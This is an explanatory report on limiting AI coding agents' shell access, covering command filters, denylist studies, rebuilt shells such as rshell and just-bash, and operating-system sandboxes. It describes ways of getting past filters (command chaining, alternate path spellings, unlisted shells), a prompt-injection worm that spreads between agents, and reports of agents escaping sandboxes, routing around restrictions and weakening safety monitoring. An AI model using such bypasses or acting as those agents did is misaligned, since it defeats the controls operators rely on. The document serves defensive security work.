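The `find` program shows how hard it can be to predict what a command will do. It lists files, but it also has an option that deletes the files it finds. Claude Code normally lets the agent list files with `find` without asking for approval. According to Anthropic, it does ask if the command contains an unquoted filename pattern, because `find` might treat a matching file name as an option.

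A filter can also get the prediction wrong. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE-2025-66032, a flaw in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.93. Those versions accepted some commands as read-only that were not, because they did not correctly interpret a shell variable and some shortened options. `rssh` had a similar problem when it and `rsync` treated different points as the end of a command's options. A developer can avoid the guesswork by writing a new shell for agents, as the software company Datadog has done.

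Filters have an advantage over restricted mode because they can check a command's arguments, which restricted mode's ban on slashes in command names does not cover. For example, a filter could let an agent run `tail` on the web server's logs but ask a person before letting it run `tail` on any other file.

### Restricted Bash and agents

Documented uses of `rbash` with AI agents are scarce. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *ssh-llm-connect* describes a tool that lets Claude Code work on other machines over SSH. The tool stops the agent from running `ssh` directly, so it has to connect through a helper program. The tool's documentation describes it as "guardrails against honest mistakes by an AI agent" and recommends adding a forced command, `rbash` or a read-only account on the server for real isolation. This recommendation does not show that anyone has tried `rbash` with an agent.

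The needs of coding agents probably explain much of this. GNU's advice to permit only a few verified programs is hard to apply to an agent that writes and tests software, because the agent usually needs an interpreter or compiler and has to run code it has just written. An agent that only answered questions about the web server's logs would fit the restricted account much better, since it could manage with the same four programs as the support staff.

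### Three filters that missed something

AutoGPT, an open-source agent, let its users supply an allowlist or a denylist of shell commands. It checked only the first word of each command line against the list. One line can contain several commands, so a line that began with a permitted command could also run one the list was meant to block. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-1881* (2024), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists version 0.5.1 as the first fixed version.

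Restricted Bash avoids this mistake because it splits the line into commands itself and checks each one just before running it. A filter needs its own code to split the line, and that code has to split it the same way Bash does.

AutoGPT's denylist had a second flaw, which MITRE's *Shell Command Denylist Bypass in significant-gravitas/autogpt* (2024) records as CVE-2024-6091. A user could deny a program by listing both its name and its full path. But Unix accepts many ways of writing the same path, and AutoGPT compared the text without working out which file it referred to, so a blocked program could get past the list if its path was written differently. The record gives this flaw a severity score of 9.8 as well.

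Restricted mode has no need to recognize these spellings. Each of them contains a slash, so Bash refuses them all.

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had a different gap, which its developers fixed in version 4.5.97. It offered a strict mode that blocked a list of programs, several of which make network connections. PraisonAI compared only the file name at the end of a command's first word with this list, so an agent could not have evaded it by writing the directory differently. But the list left out the two most common shells. An agent could start one of them and use it to run the blocked programs, according to Mondoo, a security company that republishes the advisory (GHSA-r4f2-3m54-pp7q). Sarnath K found much the same problem in 2012 in an `rbash` account that still had Bash in its PATH.

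According to the advisory, PraisonAI's modes relied on matching text and did not isolate commands through the operating system, so nothing else restricted a command once it passed the filter. The advisory suggests splitting the command text into words and starting the program directly, without passing the text to a shell. This would stop a command from containing hidden extra ones, but it would not be enough on its own, because PraisonAI could still start a shell as an ordinary program if the denylist did not name it.

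### Allow, ask and deny

Agents now commonly sort commands with three lists. A Claude Code user might write these rules for a software project:

```
"allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"],
"ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
"deny":  ["Bash(rm *)"]
```

The first rule lets the agent run the project's tests at any time. The second makes Claude Code ask a person before the agent sends changes to a shared server. The third blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. The `*` stands for any text that follows.

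Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. In Manual mode, it requires the user's approval for most commands that match no rule, but runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, without approval. In auto mode, a classifier reviews commands in the user's place. Claude Code itself applies the rules, so they hold even if the model fails to follow an instruction in its prompt.

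This filter checks commands much more thoroughly than AutoGPT's. It splits a line wherever a shell operator separates two commands, so `npm test && git push` needs a person's approval, although `npm test` alone would run without a prompt. It also finds commands inside loops and command substitutions, and commands run through some wrapper programs, such as `timeout`, which runs a command with a time limit.

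Some of Claude Code's checks cover the same ground as Bash's restrictions but are less strict. Restricted Bash would refuse a command that sets PATH, while Claude Code requires a person's approval, even if the rest of the command is read-only. Restricted Bash also bans all output redirection, whereas Claude Code checks the target file against the user's rules for editing files. Claude Code also asks for approval if it can't parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

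Anthropic warns that a deny rule in Claude Code covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule that names a program does not match the same program called by its full path. Rules about files apply to the file commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not to a Python script that opens the file directly. For limits that do not depend on a command's text, Anthropic directs users to Claude Code's sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

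The ask list adds a person's judgment, but people get tired of being asked. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of requests. They conclude that the ask list largely turns into an allowlist, which leaves the denylist to do most of the blocking. The figure doesn't prove that people approve without reading, since a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that people approve.

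Other evidence also suggests that approval prompts wear people down. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found fourteen public reports of problems with the approval system in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. In one, an operator who was spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals switched to a weaker setting. In another, a user chose "Always Allow" for a harmless command, and OpenClaw added the shell that ran it to the allowlist, which made the approval system useless.

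UT Austin's course *Permissions and sandboxing* advises students to add an allow rule only when a permission prompt annoys them and they can explain why skipping it is safe. It also distinguishes between when an agent must ask for permission and what it can access. Codex has a separate setting for each.

### How complete denylists are

Suppose a user tries to keep an agent from reading a file of passwords by denying the half-dozen commands that people normally use to display a file. Many other programs can also print a file's contents, sometimes as a side effect of their main function. Chen and Lin set out to measure how often real denylists leave such gaps.

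They collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules in total, from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these denylists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. Most came from small projects, and only 80 from projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like.

The study covers seven things that a command can do to files, namely read, write, create, delete or copy them, change their permissions, and change their owner or group. A list blocks one of these operations incompletely if it refuses at least one command that performs the operation and lets through at least one other. For each operation, Chen and Lin calculated:

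```
incomplete rate = lists that block the operation incompletely
                  / lists that block at least one command for it
```

A list with no rules affecting file ownership therefore does not count as failing to protect it. The definition also depends on which files a rule covers. If a list blocks the display of password files, it fails when another command can display those same files. It doesn't matter whether the agent can read the project's introduction.

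Chen and Lin built a program called ShellSieve to find commands that the lists had missed. It gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the documentation for each program on a standard Debian system and prompts it to list which of the seven operations that program could perform, and with what arguments. ShellSieve then runs each suggestion in a sandbox and checks the result. For example, to test whether a program can read a file, ShellSieve puts a unique marker in the file and looks for it in the program's output. If a suggestion fails, ShellSieve sends the error back to the model, which can revise the suggestion up to five times.

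Language models sometimes invent options that don't exist, so a suggested command counts only if it has worked when run. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so someone could probably find the gaps in a particular list cheaply too.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete, depending on the operation. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations. Only 11 lists came from them, so this is weak evidence that experienced developers write better lists. The rate stayed above 44.4% in every popularity group and above 46.2% for each of the three agents.

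The number of extra commands that an average incomplete list would have to block varied a great deal.

| Operation | Further commands to block, on average |
|---|---|
| Reading a file | 217 |
| Creating a file | 98 |
| Writing to a file | 97 |
| Deleting a file | 54 |
| Copying a file | 39 |
| Changing owner or group | 11 |
| Changing permissions | 3 |

A user could put all 217 programs on a denylist, but the agent would lose many that it needs for ordinary work. Chen and Lin think this is one reason the gaps exist. They found 35 programs that could perform several of the seven operations and 109 that could perform only one. The versatile programs got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the others. People may leave a versatile program off a denylist because they want the agent to use it for something else. An administrator choosing programs for a restricted account has to make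 the same compromise.

Lack of knowledge seems to matter too, since less widely used programs were generally more likely to be missing from the lists. Chen and Lin also tested whether list authors overlook programs because the relevant feature is hard to discover, by comparing their results with a collection of short community-written guides to common commands. Among programs whose guide mentioned an operation, 40.1% could get past a denylist for it, compared with 5.7% of the rest. This suggests that the features are not hidden, but the comparison is partly circular, because a program whose guide describes reading files can nearly always read them, and only programs that can read files can be gaps in a denylist for reading files.

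Professional developers also miss programs when they write these lists. In auto mode, Claude Code has a built-in list of interpreters, shells and similar programs that a user's allow rules can't approve automatically, so commands on it have to go to the language-model judge. Chen and Lin found that the list left out a text-processing language that is present on every Unix system and can start a shell, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

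The percentages and counts in the table are lower bounds, because a better search could only raise them. A different model might suggest methods that this one missed. ShellSieve tested each program alone, although an agent can combine programs in a pipeline. It used a standard installation, and a developer's machine may have more programs. Chen and Lin also left out network operations, such as sending a file to another computer, which may be what a user fears most.

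In another respect, the study may overstate the lists' failures. It has no category for running code, so it counts a rule against an interpreter as an attempt to block every file operation the interpreter can perform. Someone who denied Python only to make the agent use another language could therefore be counted as having tried and failed to block reading and deletion. The rates measure how much a list covers, not how often its author failed to achieve what they wanted.

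### A filter that scores commands

There are better filters than these denylists, such as Liu and colleagues' CARE, which examines a command in three stages before the shell receives it.

It first rewrites the text in a standard form. It removes unnecessary quotation marks, unwraps commands that sit inside other commands, and decodes some common disguises, all without running anything. In the second stage, it gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. These cover the kind of action, the files involved, any match with 139 known dangerous patterns, and the structure of the command. CARE combines them with fixed weights:

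```
total = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure
```

CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15 and blocks one with a total of 0.35 or more. If the total is in between, CARE blocks the command when one kind of evidence is especially strong, such as an attempt to write to a protected file. Otherwise, the third stage uses a language model to decide.

In one of the paper's examples, a command starts a second shell and sets a script to run when that shell exits. CARE scored it 0.60 for the kind of action, because it started another shell, and zero for everything else. The total was 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.18, so CARE passed the command to the language model. The model identified it as an attempt to keep something running after the command had finished, and CARE blocked it. A simple list of dangerous program names could easily have missed the command.

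Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous. It caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked three safe ones (0.91%). Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of blocked commands that were dangerous, was 85.64%. A filter with 22 text patterns blocked no safe commands but caught only 17.27% of the dangerous ones.

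In a test with 300 harmless tasks and up to five attempts at each, an agent completed 65.33% with CARE, the same as with no filter. On other collections of commands, however, CARE wrongly blocked between 8% and 13% of the safe ones.

Most commands that an agent writes are harmless, so a filter that rarely blocks safe commands can still produce more false alarms than correct refusals. Liu and colleagues work through a case in which 100 out of 10,000 commands are dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 of those and let 24 through. It would also block about 90 safe commands, which is less than 1% of the safe commands but more than half of all its refusals.

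They then measured how much harm remained when commands ran. A language model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for harmful actions, and the researchers used a container to run the ones that each filter allowed. Without a filter, 74.83% of the commands succeeded, compared with 52.50% with CARE. The version without the language-model stage reduced this to 37.33%, but it wrongly blocked six safe commands in the main test instead of three.

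The language model evidently approved some harmful commands that the fixed rules had marked as doubtful. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the same model wrote the commands. If so, a model from another company might be a better judge, but they did not test this.

One filter allowed less harm than either version of CARE, at 26.33%, but it blocked more than half of the safe commands in three other tests, so people would probably turn it off. The paper describes CARE as "partial risk reduction rather than complete containment". CARE checks each command separately, so it can also miss a harmful plan that an agent carries out in several innocent-looking steps.

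### An allowlist that covered only the shell

An allowlist lets the agent run only the commands on it, so there is no need to find 217 ways of reading a file. Zhang and colleagues tested a strict allowlist against a worm, an attack that copies itself from one agent to the next.

The worm targeted OpenClaw, which reads a set of instruction files at the start of each session. The worm is a message that persuades an agent to add the attacker's instructions to one of these files. When the agent next starts, it carries out the instructions and passes them on to other agents in the same chat channels. Those agents may do the same.

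The allowlist had six commands (`ls`, `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `wc` and `date`), which display files, count their contents or show the time. Zhang and colleagues report its results together with those for a setting that turned off the shell tool entirely, because both blocked every command the attack used. They ran the test with four language models.

| Stage of the attack | Success rate without restrictions | With the shell restricted |
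|---|---|---|
| Instructions saved in the agent's files | 79% | 75% |
| Harmful action carried out | 71% | 0% |
| Instructions passed to another agent | 76% | 70% |

The allowlist blocked every harmful command. But the worm kept spreading at almost the same rate, because OpenClaw writes files with a separate tool that doesn't use the shell. For the same reason, `rbash` would have made no difference to the spread. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attack that needs no shell commands could still do harm. Only OpenClaw's container sandbox, which also confined the file-writing tool, reduced all three rates to zero.

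*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own filter, which checks each proposed Bash command against a list of forbidden patterns. A determined agent can get around the filter by using a tool other than Bash. Anyone setting up a filter therefore has to list all of an agent's tools, not just its shell commands.

Few OpenClaw users seem to restrict commands, even though filters are available. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 configuration files from GitHub that people had used or were using, and none restricted which commands the agent could run. Most of the backup files among them required a login to reach the agent, so their owners had given some thought to security. People who publish their settings may not be typical users, however.

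### Mistakes and determined agents

Filters are most useful against mistakes. A model about to delete the wrong directory has no reason to disguise the command, so it will probably write it in the usual form, which deny rules match. UT Austin describes deny patterns as "guardrails against accidents". The course instructor's own settings let the agent run almost any command without asking, with about twenty rules against familiar disasters such as erasing the home directory. The instructor also keeps copies of important work elsewhere, reviews the agent's changes, and tells students not to start with such loose settings.

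Agents are built to keep trying after a refusal, and users generally want them to. In Liu and colleagues' five-attempt test, the most cautious filter issued 529 refusals over 300 harmless tasks, and the agent took an average of 2.86 turns per task, compared with 1.69 without a filter. Trying again is sensible when a filter has wrongly blocked a safe command, but an agent that looks for another command after every refusal is also testing the filter for gaps.

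Anthropic has found that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". It has seen Claude models escape from a sandbox to complete a task. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

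These accounts of individual incidents don't show how often an ordinary coding agent behaves this way. But a denylist with dozens of gaps is poor protection against an agent that does, particularly if it can write as many different Unix commands as the model that ShellSieve used to find the gaps.

An agent may also follow instructions hidden in web pages or files as though they came from the user. This attack is known as prompt injection. Chen and Lin assume that an attacker can choose the agent's commands this way and has read the denylist. The second assumption is realistic for public projects, which often store the list alongside their code.

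Users can reduce further attempts by deciding what happens after a refusal. If a user rejects a command in Claude Code and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working. If the user rejects it without a comment, Claude Code normally ends the agent's turn. This is slower, but it lets the user see what the agent was trying to do before it tries something else.

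## Shells rebuilt without access to the machine's programs

A command filter has to predict what Bash, and any program Bash starts, will do with a piece of text. Datadog avoided this by writing a new shell for agents and all its commands. The agent still writes ordinary shell commands, which language models do well because their training data contains many of them, but Bash and the standard `grep` and `tail` don't run on the machine.

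A rebuilt shell is an interpreter whose commands are all builtins. When the agent writes `grep`, the interpreter calls a function in its own code that searches text the way `grep` does. Bash's restrictions stop applying when a child process replaces its copy of the shell with a new program. A rebuilt shell never runs another program, so its checks apply to everything the agent's commands do.

### Datadog's rshell

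Datadog, which sells software for monitoring servers, has a shell called rshell. In a preview programme, Datadog lets Claude Code, Codex and its own Bits AI send commands to customers' servers, so without an SSH account, an agent can read logs or find out why a network connection is failing.

The shell runs inside the Private Action Runner, a process that the customer installs on each server. According to Datadog's *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)*, the AI agent sends a command to Datadog's systems, which forward it to the runner. The shell runs the command there, and the output returns by the same route. The preview page says this happens without "sending any data from the host", which can't be quite right, because whatever a command prints leaves the machine. It therefore matters which files the agent can read, even if it can't change any.

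In version 7.86 of Datadog's monitoring software, rshell has about forty commands. They read files, process text, and report on processes, memory and the network. Datadog wrote them in Go and left out the options that would let an agent write files or start programs. The project's *Shell Features Reference* lists what the shell accepts and refuses.

| Command | What rshell refuses | What that normally does |
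|---|---|---|
| `find` | `-delete`, and `-exec` with anything except rshell's own commands | Deletes the files it finds, or runs a program on each |
| `sed` | `-i`, and the instructions that run commands or read and write other files | Edits a file in place, among other things |
| `awk` | `system()`, pipes to other commands, `getline` and output to files | Runs programs, reads further input and writes files |
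| `sort` | `-o`, `-T` and `--compress-program` | Writes the result to a file, chooses where temporary files go, or starts a program to compress them |
| `tail` | `-f` | Waits for new lines and never finishes |

`sort` has an option that can start another program, which few administrators would suspect. On a restricted Bash account, they would have to find that option in the manual and guard against it. Datadog could leave it out of its own version of `sort`.

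Some of the changes protect information rather than files. The `ps` command, which lists running processes, shows each program's name but not its arguments, because arguments sometimes include passwords. Other changes protect the server from wasted work. `grep` and `sed` match patterns with a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so a badly written pattern can't keep a processor busy for hours.

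Datadog's *rshell* (2026), the project's introduction for programmers, explains that a program using rshell has to list the commands it permits and the directories they may read. If it lists none, every command fails. The shell also starts with an empty environment, so the agent can't read a password that the runner holds in an environment variable, and settings such as `BASH_ENV` have no effect.

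Datadog keeps the list of commands permitted on customers' servers on its own systems, with a separate list for each version of its software. It can switch off a single command immediately if someone finds a security problem in it. By contrast, some supported Linux systems did not receive a fix for the `BASH_CMDS` flaw for more than four years. Customers have to rely on Datadog to keep the list sensible, though they can narrow the permitted commands and directories in their own configuration.

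### One pipeline and one refusal

Suppose the company with the web server lets an agent answer the support staff's questions about its logs. It adds this to Datadog's configuration file:

```
private_action_runner:
  restricted_shell:
    allowed_paths:
      - /var/log/web/
    allowed_commands:
      - rshell:find
      - rshell:grep
      - rshell:tail
```

These entries can only narrow what Datadog already permits, so Datadog's own list has to cover `/var/log/web` too. The agent then sends a pipeline to find the latest timeouts:

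```
grep timeout /var/log/web/error.log | tail -n 5
```

1. rshell reads the whole line and looks for syntax that it doesn't support. It accepts pipelines, so it continues.
2. It finds `grep` and `tail` on the list of permitted commands and calls its own code for each.
3. The code for `grep` asks to open the log. rshell checks that the file is inside a permitted directory and opens it for reading.
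4. `grep` passes the matching lines to `tail` within the same process, and `tail` keeps the last five.
5. The runner returns those five lines to Datadog's systems, which pass them to the agent.

Later, the agent decides that the old logs are taking up too much space:

```
find /var/log/web -name '*.old' -delete
```

A `find` command with `-delete` has valid syntax, and `find` is on the list of permitted commands, but rshell's version of `find` rejects `-delete`, so no files are changed. An agent that keeps trying might next use `find` to run `rm` on each file, but rshell has no `rm`, and `find` can run only commands that rshell permits. If the agent tries to overwrite one of the files by redirecting output to it, rshell refuses the whole line before running any of it, because it allows output to be redirected only to `/dev/null`.

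In rshell, the code that would delete the files also blocks the deletion, so the agent can't get around the block by spelling the command differently, as it might with a text filter.

rshell can write files if the program using it turns on what Datadog calls remediation mode. Redirection then works inside directories that the program has marked as writable, and two more commands become available for emptying logs. Version 7.82.0 of Datadog's software added an action that runs rshell this way. The guide for 7.86 still states that files cannot be created, modified or deleted, which is true only of the default mode.

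### just-bash and its imaginary files

The open-source shell just-bash takes the same approach further by simulating the file system as well. It is written in TypeScript for developers who want to give an agent a shell inside their own application. By default, the file system exists only in memory. The developer supplies some files, which the agent can read, change and delete without touching the disk.

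just-bash resets variables, functions and the current directory after each call but keeps the files, so an agent can save a result in one call and read it in the next. It accepts much more of Bash than rshell does, including functions and `while` loops, and offers commands such as `rm`, `cp` and `chmod`. They are harmless here because the agent can damage only its own copy. An agent may even type `bash`, which in a badly configured `rbash` account gave Sarnath K an unrestricted shell. In just-bash it runs the same interpreter again.

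Developers can also connect the shell to real files. One option reads from a directory on the disk but keeps all changes in memory, so an agent's edits leave the original files unchanged. Another writes directly to the directory. The documentation advises developers to point that option at a workspace and keep it away from the code of just-bash or any other trusted program.

An agent can write a loop that never ends, so just-bash by default stops a loop after 10,000 iterations, a script after 10,000 commands, and a function that keeps calling itself at a depth of 100. Developers can change these limits. rshell leaves out `while` loops and functions, and the program using it can set a time limit for the whole script.

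In just-bash, network access and the `curl` command are unavailable until the developer configures them. The developer lists the web addresses the agent may contact, and just-bash checks each redirect against the list as well. It permits only requests that fetch a page or its headers unless the developer allows more. If a site needs a password, just-bash can add it after the request leaves the shell, so the agent never sees it. The list still needs care because an agent can send data out by putting it in the address of a page it fetches. However, the interactive shell that comes with the source code has full internet access by default.

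Socket's *just-bash*, a package page that reproduces the project's documentation for version 3.0.2 of June 2026, labels the software beta and warns that running everything "without VM isolation" introduces additional risk. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The developers say they designed the code to withstand attempts to break out into the surrounding program, and they recommend a separate service, Vercel Sandbox, to anyone who needs a full virtual machine that can run any program.

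### Beside the rules of restricted Bash

Most of the rules in Bash's restricted mode block a way to reach some program or file on the machine. If a shell doesn't provide that way in the first place, the rule is unnecessary. The table assumes that rshell runs in its default mode and that just-bash keeps its files in memory.

| Restricted Bash | rshell | just-bash |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses `cd` | Allows it inside the permitted directories | Allows it, within the imaginary files |
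| Refuses a slash in a command name | Finds only the commands on its list | Allows `/bin/ls`, which runs its own `ls` |
| Fixes `PATH` | Runs no programs from the machine's directories | Has no real programs for `PATH` to lead to |
| Refuses `exec`, `enable -f`, `hash -p` and `command -p` | Lacks these builtins | Cannot start a real program or load compiled code |
| Refuses output redirection | Allows it only to `/dev/null` | Allows it, to files in memory |
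| Limits where `.` and `history` find files | Lacks both | Reads and writes only files in memory |
| Ignores or fixes certain inherited variables | Starts with an empty environment | Receives only the variables the developer supplies |
| Refuses to turn the restrictions off | Takes its settings from the program that calls it | Takes its settings from the program that calls it |
| Runs scripts without restrictions | Has no command for running a script file | Runs scripts in the same interpreter |

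The rebuilt shells are more permissive than restricted Bash in several ways. For example, rshell can let the agent use `cd` because it checks each file when a command opens it.

Unlike restricted Bash, both shells also control which files a command can read. With the configuration above, rshell refuses to open `/etc/os-release`, which the support staff can read on the log-reading account. In just-bash, the file exists only if the developer has put it there.

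In these default forms, both shells meet the condition for containment, since they have no external programs to start and leave no file behind for another program to run. A developer can undo this with one setting. rshell has an option for running real programs, and a developer who turns it on must again decide which programs are safe. If just-bash is set to write to a real directory, an agent could leave a script there that a person or an automatic job later runs in an ordinary shell. The same could happen in rshell's remediation mode if anything on the server runs files from a writable directory.

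A rebuilt shell also covers only the commands that go through it. Zhang and colleagues' worm spread through a file-writing tool that their shell allowlist didn't apply to. According to Datadog's preview page, agents can invoke "on-demand scripts" on the servers as well as shell commands, so a customer needs to know what else the runner will do for an agent.

### The code that has to be right

An agent in one of these shells can get out only through a mistake in the interpreter, in a command that someone has added, or in the checks on file paths. That is a much shorter list than all the programs on a Linux machine and their options, but a mistake may do more damage. Someone who escapes from `rbash` gets the permissions of a limited account, while an agent that took over an interpreter would get the permissions of the process that runs it, which may hold passwords or have access to the whole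 server.

In one published version of just-bash's threat model, which sets out the attacks they expect, the developers assume that the agent's script is completely untrusted. The main defence is that the interpreter gives shell commands no way to start a process or run JavaScript, the underlying language. As a second layer, just-bash blocks the JavaScript features an attacker would want if the first layer had a flaw. The developers rate this second layer as only moderately hard to get around. Single strings and arrays already have limits, but the developers list a limit on total memory as still to be added.

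The just-bash threat model excludes anything the developer supplies. Developers can add their own commands, which run as ordinary code with all the application's permissions. If one of these commands passed its arguments to the machine's real shell, the agent could run any program. Developers are therefore responsible for the safety of the commands they add, as administrators are for the programs they add to `git-shell`.

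In April 2026, the security company Snyk's database entry for *just-bash* listed no known vulnerabilities in the package itself. This is mildly encouraging for software with about 230,000 downloads a week, but a clean record for a beta project may also mean that few people have tried hard to break it.

For rshell, the most relevant published flaws are in code that it depends on. It checks file reads with `os.Root`, a feature of Go's standard library that is supposed to keep a program's file operations inside one directory. Go's developers described three flaws in it between February and July 2026:

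- Go's *Improper access to parent directory of root in os* (2026) records that a program could open the directory above the permitted one, though not the files in it.
- In March, the Go team (2026) announced a fix for a flaw that revealed whether a file outside the directory existed and how large it was, but not its contents.
- Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026), from 7 July, describes a more serious mistake. On Unix systems, `os.Root` followed a symbolic link out of the permitted directory if the path ended in a slash.

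Twelve days before the July report, Datadog wrote in its introduction to rshell that files outside the permitted directories "cannot be opened". Version 7.79.0 of Datadog's software contained the faulty library, because it was built with Go 1.25.10 and the flaw was corrected in Go 1.25.12. Whether an agent could have used the flaw depends on how rshell prepares a path before passing it to `os.Root`, which Go's report doesn't cover. The agent would also have needed a suitable link already in a permitted directory, because rshell's default mode doesn't let it create one. GNU's warning against symbolic links in a restricted user's starting directory is therefore also good advice for rshell's permitted directories.

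Datadog's off switch would help less with a flaw like this than with a mistake in one command, because `cat`, `grep`, `tail` and the other commands that read files share the same path check. Datadog would have to switch off most of the shell or wait for customers to update.

A few commands don't use the path check. `df`, `ip route` and `ss`, which lists network connections, read system information from fixed locations, whatever directories the customer has permitted. An agent can't make them read another file, so the risk is small. But a customer who wants to hide the server's connections from an agent has to remove `ss` from the list of commands, because the list of directories doesn't affect it.

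The process that runs the interpreter can also have faults. In March 2026, Datadog (2026) fixed one in a different feature of the Private Action Runner, the one that runs scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. The runner had inserted values directly into the text of a script, so a carefully written value could make it run other code. The fault did not involve rshell, but a customer who installs the runner to use rshell has to trust the whole runner.

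### Work that needs real programs

An agent that answers questions about logs loses almost nothing in rshell. A coding agent could hardly work there, because it has to compile the program, run the tests and install libraries, all of which start programs that the interpreter's developers didn't write. Nobody is likely to rewrite a compiler as a builtin, and the purpose of a package manager is to install other people's code.

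just-bash goes some way towards meeting this need with optional versions of Python and JavaScript, which are off by default. Its Python is a special build that can't load compiled extensions or start other programs, and by default it stops after 30 seconds. An agent could use it to work through a table of figures or try out a small function. It couldn't run the test suite of a project that needs a database server. The threat model rates Python as a medium risk, higher than almost anything else on its list, so even this much costs some safety.

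A May 2026 version of rshell's feature list excludes arithmetic, `case` and most of the ways Bash can edit a variable's value. These are common in the scripts that models learn from, so a model may write a correct Bash command that rshell rejects. The built-in `help` command lists what is available, which should prevent some failed attempts.

Other developers have built shells on the same plan. Bashkit's *Threat Model* describes one that can run untrusted Bash scripts in a virtual environment, and lists numbered threats with a defence for each. gbash's *Threat Model* describes gbash as alpha software and says that anyone handling sensitive data in production should add a container or a virtual machine.

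just-bash makes the move to a virtual machine easy. It includes a version of its shell that accepts the same instructions as Vercel Sandbox, so a developer can build and test an application with the imaginary files, then switch to the real machine when the agent needs to run real programs.

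## Limits that the operating system enforces

A coding agent has to run compilers, test suites and other programs that don't exist as builtins. The operating system can limit what these programs do because they depend on its kernel to reach files and the network. To open a file, for example, a program makes a system call, which the kernel allows or refuses. The kernel applies the same limits to Bash, to `less` and to a script the agent has just written.

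The operating system enforces file permissions, so they still applied to Bob's users on RaiderNet after those users had reached a shell. But permissions depend on the account, and a coding agent usually runs under the account of the person using it, so it can also change that person's documents and other projects. An operating-system sandbox gives one process and its children less access than the account has.

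### Jails, zones and containers

The Bash manual recommends jails, zones and containers as more secure alternatives. Jails are a feature of FreeBSD and zones are a feature of Solaris, both Unix systems, while containers are the usual choice on Linux. All three give a group of processes its own view of the machine, typically with a separate file tree, process list and network.

Linux builds containers out of namespaces. The Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* describes a namespace as a wrapper around a shared resource that makes it appear to the processes inside that they have their own copy. Three of the eight types of namespace matter most for an agent's sandbox.

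- **A mount namespace** has its own arrangement of the file tree. A directory that exists on the machine can be missing from it, or be read-only.
- **A network namespace** has its own network devices. A new one has no connection to the outside.
- **A user namespace** has its own user and group numbers. Since Linux 3.8, an ordinary user can create one without special permission, so a program can set up a sandbox without running as root.

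Linux can also filter a process's system calls with a feature called seccomp, which `sudo` uses for its `noexec` option. Bash's restrictions disappear when a process starts a new program, but according to the Linux manual's *seccomp(2)*, seccomp filters stay in place and child processes inherit them.

### The log-reading account in a sandbox

Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that builds a sandbox from these parts. It begins with an empty file tree and adds only what its caller lists. The company could replace `rbash` on its log-reading account with a command like this one, adapted from an example in Bubblewrap's documentation:

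```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr \
      --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --ro-bind /var/log/web /var/log/web \
      --proc /proc --dev /dev \
      --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      --new-session \
      bash
```

Each `--ro-bind` makes an existing directory visible inside the sandbox but read-only. The two `--unshare` options hide the machine's other processes and its network. The last word starts Bash without restricted mode. A finished set-up would need a few more options, but these are enough to show the difference.

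The support staff could now change directory, alter PATH, type full paths and redirect output. They could also start a second shell from inside `less`, but it would be in the same namespaces as the first. They could see the system's programs and the web logs but not anyone's home directory, and they could not connect to another computer. Any file they saved would be held in memory and lost when the session ended.

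The administrator no longer has to study every feature of `less`. Because `--ro-bind` shows the system's original directories, the administrator also doesn't have to maintain a second copy of them, a task Berger hoped to avoid in 1986. The administrator must still choose the right directories and options. According to Bubblewrap's documentation, the protection is "entirely determined by the arguments" it receives, so a careless command can produce a sandbox that protects very little.

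### Claude Code's sandbox

In its October 2026 documentation, Anthropic describes a sandbox around each shell command that Claude Code runs and any processes the command starts. Claude Code uses Bubblewrap for this on Linux and the built-in Seatbelt framework on macOS.

By default, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. It can read nearly everything the user can, including files that hold passwords and access keys, unless the user denies access to them. Anthropic provides no built-in list of such files, so users have to name the ones they want to protect.

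Some files in the working directory stay read-only because other programs act on them later. These include Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, and Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments. If an agent could edit its settings, one command could loosen the limits on the next. On Linux, the sandbox also protects certain settings files that don't exist yet by putting empty read-only files in their place while a command runs. Startup files pose the same problem for Bash's restricted mode, which leaves the administrator to protect them.

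Claude Code runs a proxy outside the sandbox that passes on network connections. On Linux, the sandboxed command runs in a network namespace with no connection of its own. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Programs find the proxy through environment variables. The proxy checks the name of each site against the user's list of allowed domains, which starts empty. When a command first needs a new site, Claude Code normally asks the user, or in auto mode has a classifier review the request.

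A permitted program can get around restricted Bash by ignoring a variable such as `SHELL`, but a program that ignores the proxy variables in Claude Code's sandbox fails to connect. This also blocks some harmless work, because plain `ssh` and most database drivers don't use the proxy and can't reach even an allowed site.

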